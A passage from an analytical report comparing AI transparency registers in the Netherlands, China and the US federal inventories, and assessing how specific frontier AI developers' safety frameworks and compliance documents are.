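That promise may have had some effect. The dashboard's largest monthly increase, 81 entries, came in December 2025, and growth then slowed to between 20 and 34 entries a month. A political deadline can apparently increase registration without a law, at least for a while. But the increase doesn't mean that all the important systems are now registered. In June 2026 the register had 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 "other" ones, so about half of its entries were in the least sensitive category.

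DataGuidance's *Netherlands* describes a 2024 survey by the country's Court of Audit, in which 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register. Many of the others may not have belonged there, since 167 were still experimental and the register doesn't have to include every system.

Local coverage has improved but is still patchy. Nieuwenhuizen, a Dutch researcher whose interviews are discussed below, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. On the June 2026 dashboard, 195 of the 342 municipalities had at least one entry. Amsterdam had 69 and the small municipality of Asten had 13, while Maastricht and Zwolle had none. The government news article *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (Digital Government, 2026) reports more than 500 "participating" organisations, but nearly 90 municipalities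 had joined the register without publishing anything.

Other catalogues give a rough idea of what national registers miss. Das and Guha checked how many systems in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue of government technology, also appeared in the national registers.

| Country | Systems in the European catalogue | Also found in the national register |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 65 | 48 |
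| France | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 6 |

The figures are low partly because systems with different names and descriptions are hard to match. The catalogue and the registers also differ in scope, since the British duty, for example, doesn't cover local councils. But Norway's result shows that a high overlap is possible, and someone who relied on the Dutch or British register alone would apparently miss a lot.

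The omissions may also be deliberate. Peljto and colleagues cite research by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who found that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out subjects such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A register can therefore have excellent entries and still omit the systems most likely to harm people. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI will have a similar gap by law, because systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public can't see. A European equivalent of DARAT would probably be listed in that section, along with its risk factors.

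### What Chinese regulators see

Under China's filing system, known as Beian, the regulator receives a long file and the public gets a few lines, which is the opposite of Britain's arrangement. The two countries' duties also apply to different organisations, so comparing them can show how the registers differ in design but not which government oversees AI better.

| | British standard | Chinese filing system |
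|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Central departments and some related public bodies | Companies that offer AI services to the public |
| Effect of not registering | The organisation can still use the tool | The company can't legally launch the service |
| Who examines the submission | Nobody outside the organisation | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices |
| What the public can read | Both tiers of the record | Six basic items, including the algorithm's name and purpose |
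| Deadline for reporting changes | None | Ten working days |
| Penalty | No formal penalty | Fines, removal of the service and, in extreme cases, prosecution |

Chinese companies must submit a security self-assessment, and Pi and colleagues found seven versions of the template, depending on what the algorithm does. The version for recommendation systems focuses on bias and manipulation, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The British government uses a single template for everything from a simple statistical rule to a chatbot.

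Developers of large models must also give Chinese regulators their rules for labelling training data, the questions they use to test the model and a list of blocked keywords. They then go through rounds of consultation and testing with local officials. The keyword list shows that the regulators examine models partly to control speech. The regulations apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

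A regulator that can refuse a launch is well placed to demand more than vague answers. It is hard to say whether Chinese officials use this power, and Pi and colleagues doubt that they have the capacity to verify everything they receive. Companies may have learned to fill the self-assessments with phrases that pass review, but outsiders can't check because they never see the files. British records are public, so anyone can show if one is thin.

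Even the few public lines have some value in bulk. By November 2025, Chinese companies and other bodies had made 5,822 filings, which the government publishes in batches as Word documents. Pi and colleagues compiled them and found that generative AI accounted for nearly 88%. A DeepSeek filing appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. An attentive reader could have learned from that entry that a model was coming, though not how it worked. Even when an entry has no detail, an overseer can still learn from it that a system exists.

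### Who reads them, and who learns from writing them

The best evidence on how people use these registers comes from the Netherlands. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people from public organisations that fill in the registers and from oversight authorities and campaigning groups that might use them. The authorities and campaigners did not find the registers useful, and the public organisations were selective about what they disclosed.

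Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to Peljto and colleagues' account of the research. This is the information an overseer would most want, so its absence is a fairly good explanation for the lack of interest. The two problems may also reinforce each other, since officials have little reason to improve entries that regulators and journalists don't read, and readers have little reason to return to thin entries.

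Nieuwenhuizen also found a possible benefit in the registers, which she calls "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". To fill in an entry, an official has to work out whether the system is justified, what law permits it and how the organisation manages its risks. This may discipline the organisation even if nobody reads the entry.

For example, a staff member at ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, told Digital Government that the national register had prompted ACM to update and expand its internal list of algorithms. Digital Government is a government site that promotes the register, so we shouldn't expect it to publish articles about agencies that learned nothing. The account is still plausible, because an organisation has to list its algorithms before it can publish the list.

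There are two reasons to be cautious about this benefit. First, interviews can show that officials believe they became more careful, but not that they stopped using a bad system. Second, the benefit comes from writing the entry, so an organisation that never updates it benefits only once. DARAT's forces described 46 risk factors in 2022 but didn't revisit the record when their plans changed.

Some evidence from Britain suggests that watchdogs find registers useful. Amnesty International drew on British records when it investigated how police forces use algorithms, though it also needed other sources. Anyone trying to find out what happened to DARAT would need other sources too. Campaigners may find a register most useful as a list of systems to ask about.

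### Are later entries thinner than earlier ones?

Two measurements suggest that agencies now fill in more of the Dutch register's form. In August 2023, when the register had about 160 entries, Janssen found that 54.86% of all fields were blank. In Das and Guha's data from 2026, nearly all the Dutch entries fell into a group whose fields were 84.3% complete on average, or about 16% blank.

The real improvement was probably smaller. Janssen counted the register's own fields, including minor ones such as a web address. Das and Guha combined related fields into broader types and ignored others, which makes a record look fuller. The form also changed between the two dates. New entries have had to follow the final version of the Dutch standard since February 2024, but organisations may keep older entries in the older format. A later entry may therefore be fuller because the software rejects blanks,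 even if its author is no more candid.

Register entries cover human rights even less well. Janssen found the field for the Dutch government's human rights impact assessment blank in 89% of entries. Nieuwenhuizen's 5% suggests such assessments were still rare when she did her research, and the Customs and transfer tax entries suggest officials still skip the subject for algorithms they consider impactful.

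The Customs text from December 2024 explains that the algorithm uses companies' import declarations and describes what it looks for in them. The transfer tax text from September 2025 names the two tax breaks the model checks and explains that it flags returns on grounds that come from the law. Neither is boilerplate, and the later one isn't noticeably less detailed. But a third entry, changed within minutes of the transfer tax one, opens with only "Data analysis for insight and overview of administrative measure closures", which most readers wouldn't understand. These two entries from the same afternoon differ more than the two from nine months apart, so a few examples can't establish a trend.

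The register shows when each entry was last changed, but the dashboard counts only entries and organisations, so it is unclear how many entries have changed since publication. The date also doesn't show whether an official added a risk assessment or corrected punctuation. A researcher could count the substantive changes by comparing versions in the register's daily web archive.

If the Dutch entries become more generic, software suppliers may be the reason. In February 2024 the register began offering officials ready-made descriptions to speed up their work, starting with nine from companies that sell mainly to municipalities. It later added more, including some for software that removes personal details from documents. These texts may account for some of the register's rapid growth. They could also weaken the discipline that Nieuwenhuizen found, because an official who starts from a finished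 description has less to work out.

Coverage of purchased software already seems weak. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an October article from Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, describes purchased algorithms as a blind spot and the register's entries as incomplete.

A supplier can probably describe its own anonymisation software better than forty municipalities could. But each municipality has to describe who checks the output, how often the software misses a name, and what happens to a resident whose details get out, because the supplier doesn't know these things.

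## What happens when the same US agencies must report their AI every year?

The US inventories are the best official series for studying drift. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has combined the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds into files that researchers can compare. The entries changed a lot between rounds, but only new wording about the same system could be drift, and changes can also come from a new form or new systems.

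### The early inventories

A 2020 census found 157 uses of AI at 64 of 142 federal agencies, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). That December, Executive Order 13960 required agencies to start publishing inventories of their AI uses. Das and colleagues report that *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), which assessed how agencies were carrying out the government's AI directives, found that roughly half or more had not published the required inventory.

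Most agencies that did publish inventories made mistakes. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories containing about 1,200 uses of AI. It found that five were comprehensive and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required items such as the system's stage of development, and two listed software that the agencies later decided wasn't AI.

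Participation has improved since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 reporting agencies in 2023, none of them small, and 41 in 2025, including 11 small ones.

But some agencies are still far behind. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers replied that the project wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. But OMB's rules require agencies to list pilots whatever their impact.

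### What each round asked for

| Round | Agencies | Entries | Fields in the public file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 37 at first release | 1,757 at first release, later 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 36 |

OMB kept the yearly reporting requirement in memorandum M-25-21, and the latest known instructions are in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies must list every AI use, from pre-deployment to retirement, except national security systems and most basic and applied research. They can withhold information that the law protects, but they cannot withhold information to conceal inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

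Agencies report AI used for any of twenty common office tasks, such as summarising reports, in a separate list with no details about each use. For deployed "high-impact" systems, they must answer nine extra questions about matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

The previous form, set out in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), asked for more.

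| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Questions affected |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Can the AI act without direct human involvement? How does the agency notify people? Can they opt out? What has the agency done about unequal performance across demographic groups? |
| Added | Has the agency trained the operators? Is there a fail-safe? Who is the vendor? Why isn't a system that OMB presumes to be high-impact actually high-impact? |
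| Narrowed | Risk questions, which covered all rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, now cover only deployed high-impact ones |
| Optional in 2025 | A link to public source code |

The dropped questions include some of the most useful ones for people scored by a model. In 2024, more than 60% of the answers to the question about human involvement were "no", meaning the AI could not act alone. Readers of the 2025 file can't check whether that is still true.

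A new form can also make answers more complete but less specific. In 2023 agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries included a technique, sometimes one as specific as "convolutional neural networks". OMB dropped the question in 2024 and brought it back in 2025 with a fixed list of answers. The share of entries with an answer rose to 99.3%, but because agencies had to choose from OMB's list, many answers are now only general terms such as "classical machine learning" or "computer vision".

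Only eight subjects appear in all three rounds, mostly basics such as the system's name and stage of development. Nobody can use the series to study how agencies wrote about risk in 2023, because that year's form had no questions about risk.

OMB has also let agencies remove old entries sooner. In 2024, agencies had to keep retired systems in their inventories and mark them as no longer in use. Under the 2025 instructions, they need to list a retired system in only one more inventory.

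### New entries

The inventory grew by 1,478 entries between the updated 2024 list and the 2025 list. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of that growth, as its entries rose from 18 to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use of AI hadn't changed much. It had begun to include research projects it previously left out.

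The number of entries in the riskiest category rose from about 340 in 2024 to about 430 in 2025, but their share of all entries fell from roughly 16% to 12%. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which has only one high-impact system. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been between 13% and 14%. Most of the remaining fall could reflect other newcomers, the new definition, or agencies' judgments about old systems, which might include playing down risks. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

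Systems can also disappear from the inventories. The Justice Department listed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, which includes facial recognition, in its 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. The rules at the time let agencies remove systems that no longer met the inclusion criteria, so the omission doesn't prove that the FBI stopped using Rekognition.

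### The same systems, a year later

Das and colleagues tried to isolate new wording by following the same systems and comparing only the questions that each had to answer in both 2024 and 2025. Matching the systems was needlessly hard because the public 2024 file had no identifiers and 704 of the 2025 entries lacked them. OMB forbids agencies from reusing a system's identifier but lets them delete identifiers from their public lists.

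The researchers therefore matched most systems by title. For the rest, software proposed matches based on similar titles and descriptions, and one researcher reviewed the most likely ones. They linked 1,332 systems between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three rounds. The links probably underrepresent the most heavily rewritten entries, because a system is hardest to recognise when both its name and description have changed.

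| Question | Systems required to answer both times | Blank in 2024, answered in 2025 | Of these, Justice Department | Answered in 2024, blank in 2025 | Of these, Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data trained or tested the model? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it use personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have security approval? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

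Gains at the Justice Department and losses at Veterans Affairs (VA) account for most of the changes. Excluding those, there were 35 gains and 12 losses for training data, 2 gains and 14 losses for personal information, and 5 of each for security approval, with no common trend. A government-wide average would therefore mostly reflect how the headquarters of these two departments chose to fill in the form.

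The table also counts platitudes as answers. Among entries where agencies had to list the demographic variables a model used, the share left blank fell from 57.6% to 34.5%, but the number that named any variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Some agencies said only that the system used "one or more of the demographic variables listed" in compliance with the law. Here boilerplate did replace blanks, though the answer options and the set of entries that required an answer also changed.

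Researchers can compare answers about risk only between 2024 and 2025, and a new administration took office and rewrote the form during that time. Only 26 of the 1,332 linked systems had to report on impact assessments in both years. Nine of the 26 had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025, and none changed from blank to answered. This is worrying, but the group is very small.

### Changing the label

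An agency can remove a system's risk disclosures by deciding that the system isn't high-impact. Of the 272 linked systems that agencies considered rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were not considered high-impact by 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer the risk questions for about one in six.

OMB asks for a written reason when it presumes a system to be high-impact and the agency disagrees. Sixteen of the 44 entries were marked as this kind of disagreement. The other 28 were marked simply "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and 18 of them included none.

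The written reasons often comply with the requirement only literally. The whole 2025 inventory has 109 of them but only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Justice Department are the same sentence, which repeats OMB's definition and says the system does not meet it. One of the 32 is for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department listed as rights-impacting in 2024 but not high-impact in 2025, even though it described the product's outputs identically in both years. Both years' definitions depended on whether an output was a "principal basis" for a significant decision, so the new form probably does not fully explain the change.

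Some departments wrote more useful reasons. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), explained that its facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers. That reason is specific enough for a lawyer to dispute whether it makes the system low-impact. Other changes of label look sensible, such as the Department of Energy's decision in April 2026 that two Microsoft Copilot products at a laboratory weren't high-impact after all.

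### Three systems through successive inventories

| System | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score, which immigration officers used to rate how likely a person was to abscond | Names false positives and bias as risks; lists country of origin as a factor; reports a process for contesting the result | Names only false positives; omits country of origin; states that the law precludes an appeal |
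| Care Assessment Needs Score, for VA patients | Lists the medical and social data used, and names race, sex, age and socioeconomic status as factors | Blank on data, personal information and demographic factors |
| PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend | Two entries, both rights-impacting | Two entries, one high-impact and one not |

The Hurricane Score entry is difficult to interpret. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) may have removed country of origin from the model or only from the entry. OMB had also reworded the questions, changing "key risks" to "potential impacts" and "fallback and escalation process" to "appeal process". An agency could have an internal escalation process but no legal appeal, so both of ICE's answers to the second question could be true. The 2025 answer is worse news for the person being scored but more informative. ICE also still acknowledged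 that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements. The one clear loss is the mention of bias, which ICE dropped without explanation.

The Care Assessment Needs Score is a simpler case. The VA had to answer the same questions in both years, but it described the data in detail in the first year and not at all in the second. Das and colleagues found no sign that the system itself had changed. A researcher who looked only for vague language would miss this omission.

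Both PATTERN entries describe the same kind of output, a score for the risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs considered PATTERN high-impact but the Bureau of Prisons did not, so what a reader can learn about its safeguards depends on which office wrote the entry.

The best example of text turning generic comes from a smaller VA system called Nediser. In 2024 the department compared it to a radiology resident who drafts reports for a senior doctor to review. From this, a veteran could understand what the software did and who checked it. In 2025 the department wrote that Nediser "always requires human in the loop", which would also be true of hundreds of other systems.

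### What agencies write about risk

In 2025, agencies left many risk questions blank or answered them with stock phrases. They gave no answer about potential impacts for 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact entries, 94 of them from the VA. The Justice Department often answered questions about safeguards by saying that the person responsible had relied on the department's "AI governance practices". It also reported that operator training was in progress for every high-impact system. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of high-impact entries.

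DHS used a résumé-screening tool while promising in its entry that a later assessment would identify the tool's impacts. The department was more candid about its Passenger Security Assessment Model, admitting that the model might disproportionately target certain travellers. But the department didn't say who would review a flagged traveller's case.

Some of these blanks were temporary. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA then filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others out of deployment. The total of 94 matches the number of VA blanks in OMB's combined file. A researcher who used only that file would mistake the VA's late disclosure for no disclosure. Waivers, which let an agency skip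 a safeguard, were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department didn't consider high-impact.

DHS missed the deadline and updated its inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department retired the résumé-screening tool and Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019. It also lowered the impact rating of an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the answers about safeguards it had already published. ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool from "deployed" back to "pilot" and cleared its safeguard fields too. Those fields had all read "in-progress", so little information was lost, but an overseer can no longer see that the work was unfinished.

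The same update contained one of the inventory's better entries, in which ICE named the vendor of its real-time translation tool, the risks of using it in immigration interviews, and the steps it had taken to reduce them. ICE also disclosed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

The next round may contain less about AI in hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). DHS had classified its résumé-screening tool as high-impact. An agency that follows the new advice could use a similar tool without answering any of the nine risk questions.

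## How specific are AI developers' safety frameworks and model reports?

American agencies fill in a form that OMB designed, so a reader can at least see which questions they skipped. AI developers mostly write their own questions. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, but each company decides what to measure, where to set its limits and how firmly to commit. Most studies of these frameworks score voluntary documents at a single date, so they can't show drift.

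### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks are based on a conditional promise: if a model can do something dangerous enough, the developer will add protections before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. OpenAI's voluntary policy on biological weapons is a typical example. The steps below come from passages quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

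1. OpenAI names the risk domains it tracks: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up AI research.
2. It sets capability thresholds for each domain. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, which means help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.
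3. Staff evaluate each model against the thresholds and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.
4. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks.
5. The committee recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide. They can also decide without the committee.

The threshold is fairly specific about who gets the help and what to compare it with, but it doesn't define "meaningful". The standard for safeguards, that they sufficiently minimise the risk, is much vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this "doesn't really say anything", since the same words would suit any dangerous capability. They would also suit any developer, which makes them boilerplate.

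### Alike in outline

METR looked for nine elements in the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
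| When or how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company includes something on accountability and on updating the document, which a short statement of intent can cover. Four set no conditions for halting development, which would be among the hardest commitments to keep.

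The companies' frameworks also cover similar risks. Eleven of the 12 cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is the exception. Its framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Even the thresholds resemble each other. Anthropic's concerns a model that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon. Microsoft's concerns "meaningful uplift" to someone with a similar education, and that of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory biology. All three define the person more precisely than the amount of help that would count, so two companies could test the same model, get the same result and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

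Regulation is now giving frameworks shared headings. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework written to satisfy the law, with sections on systemic risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination, followed by safety mitigations. METR's 2025 template has nearly the same headings in the same order. OpenAI may not have copied the template, since METR drew it mainly from the EU Code, which OpenAI also had to follow.

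METR's comparison also contains a small example of old text left unrevised. Its summary still refers to what "all three policies" have in common, wording from the first edition, although the page now covers 12 policies.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues assessed both what the same 12 companies' frameworks include and how detailed they are. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

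A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. It can also score 10%, 75% or 90%. Saying that a company "may consider" doing something scores lower than saying that it will do it.

The criterion on how often a company tests its models shows how this works.

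| | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Test "on an ongoing basis", and again before major updates | Test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Score on this criterion | 0% | 100% |
| Score on capability testing as a whole | 13% | 64% |

Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model, adjusted for more efficient training methods. The criterion makes up 25% of the capability testing score, which is 40% of the monitoring score, which is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. It therefore counts for 1.25% of the total, so if Amazon adopted Anthropic's rule, its overall score would rise only from about 18% to about 19%.

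The 0% seems harsh. Amazon mentioned the subject and promised to test models during training and before deployment, so it should probably have received 10% or 25% on the published scale. METR recorded only whether each element was present, and it counts Amazon, based on the same sentence, among the nine companies that cover the timing of tests.

Anthropic's rule is also harder to check than its perfect score suggests. Outsiders can tell when six months have passed, but they usually can't tell when a company's effective compute has quadrupled.

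### What the scores show

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best score any company received on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. Their discussion section gives 51% instead, because the paper contains two different ceilings for risk analysis, 39% and 28%. With either total, companies could write much more specific frameworks by adopting practices that other companies already use.

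Some of the best passages come from companies far from the frontier. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. G42 names the four officials on its governance board, whereas Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider to be leading in capabilities. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but it may also be easier for a company to make strict promises about dangerous models if it isn't close to building one.

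Companies write most precisely about subjects that have established standards. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security measures, including the encryption standard the company uses, and scored 74% for them. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. Even Amazon mainly describes the security it already has and says little about what it would change for a more dangerous model.

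The frameworks are vaguer about preventing chatbot misuse, for which no comparable standards exist. No company states a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. None expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

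However, a low score can reflect missing commitments rather than boilerplate. All 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, because none of them made even a vague promise. The overall percentage combines missing commitments with badly worded ones, so a company with a short, precise framework could score below one that covers everything imprecisely.

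Stelling and colleagues also caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their criteria, which they describe as aspirational, come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. I expect any first-generation document to score badly on them, so the gap between 18% and 54% is more informative than the gap between 18% and 100%.

The study has other limits. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that they worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and that framework ranked third. They also scored only what companies promised, and a company can make a specific promise without keeping it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Outsiders can rarely check this easily whether a company has kept its promises, because there are no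 standardised external audits.

### A second opinion from a campaigning body

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The order is nearly the same as in Stelling and colleagues' study, where Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind.

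The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the index divides frameworks into the same four subjects that Stelling and colleagues used, so both assessments give credit for the same things. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. One indicator in a different part of the index is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised.

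An independent panel of seven experts did the grading, which gives some protection against the institute's own views. But the panellists chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how far they agreed. The grades also reflect more than the frameworks' text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet each received a D-, only one step below xAI, which has published one. The institute attributes the two D- grades largely to China's regulatory environment.

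DeepSeek and Mistral, which also lack a full published framework, got an F. The EU Code requires signatories to publish a summary only in some cases, so Mistral, a French company, hasn't necessarily broken European rules.

The index is useful mainly because its panel saw later documents, which five companies had published or updated as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute describes these frameworks as fuller but reports that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. So the deadlines may have led companies to write more without fixing the main weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found.

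### The compliance text beside the voluntary one

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a compliance document on 28 May. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, so readers can compare the two kinds of document to see how legal force affects the wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its full framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code, so the AI Office may hold a more detailed version that Californians do not get.

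The next table sets it beside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the voluntary policy.

| Subject | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Help with biological weapons | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | The same threshold in almost the same words, with examples |
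| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Included, but with no thresholds |
| AI self-improvement | One threshold is a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No such figure |
| Halting development | Promises to halt at the "Critical" level until safeguards are adequate | Ties approval for further development to acceptable risk, but has no explicit promise to halt |

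The compliance framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy, so it is not simply a weaker copy. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the voluntary policy, through measures such as restrictions on political campaigning. The EU Code includes manipulation among its risks, so OpenAI had to bring it back in the compliance framework.

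But the section on manipulation contains little detail. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand, which may be right. But the EU Code calls for measurable risk tiers, and the framework's public text has none for manipulation. A reader who checked only whether the framework covered manipulation would miss this gap.

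Many of the precise details in OpenAI's compliance framework come from the rules. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as does a reference to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The language is vaguer where the law leaves the choice to the company. OpenAI implements "appropriate" mitigations, updates reports "as appropriate", and "may" ask outside experts for help.

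OpenAI also says its tiers for cyberattacks and weapons quantify what a model can do, but the tables contain hardly any quantities. For example, the most dangerous cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework doesn't specify how many. The framework also mentions test scores, fixed in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but doesn't give them. OpenAI evidently has these scores, and publishing them would let outsiders predict what it would do.

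OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary policy for details of who decides on a release. It isn't clear whether breaking a promise in that appendix would count as breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces.

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with security, incident response and tiers for evaluating models. Stelling and colleagues chose to score Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy rather than this document because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive. They didn't publish a score for the compliance framework, so it is hard to know how large the difference was.

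### Cautious, or written to be kept?

Lawyers may have caused these differences by removing anything a court could hold against the company, since SB 53 penalises broken promises but not vague ones. Alternatively, a company may include in the enforceable text only what it is sure it can do. A more modest promise would then be more useful, because the company means to keep it.

OpenAI might have dropped the figure on self-improvement to avoid a specific commitment, or because nobody can reliably measure whether AI research is going five times as fast as in 2024.

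OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts is more revealing, because consulting them is largely under its control. A company that intended to do so every time could safely promise to, but "may" lets OpenAI choose not to. This looks like caution, although OpenAI might reply that suitable experts aren't always available.

OpenAI carried the biological threshold into the enforceable document without softening it, which seems to be a counterexample. But the company took little legal risk by keeping the wording. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a prosecutor would have to show more than a bad test result.

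On balance, OpenAI's compliance framework seems cautious wherever the law left OpenAI discretion. This judgment rests on two documents from one company, written about a year apart, and some differences between them may reflect new thinking more than new liability. The only good way to tell whether OpenAI meant to keep the framework's commitments is to see whether it does, which will require evidence from inside the company.

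Anthropic has argued that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, but the law can do this only for commitments in a developer's compliance document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which remains voluntary, no longer contains the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained that change openly and at length, but SB 53 gave nobody the power to prevent it.

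### Reports on particular models

Developers also publish a report with each new model, as SB 53 now requires of the largest companies. These reports, often called model cards or system cards, contain test results and describe the safeguards.

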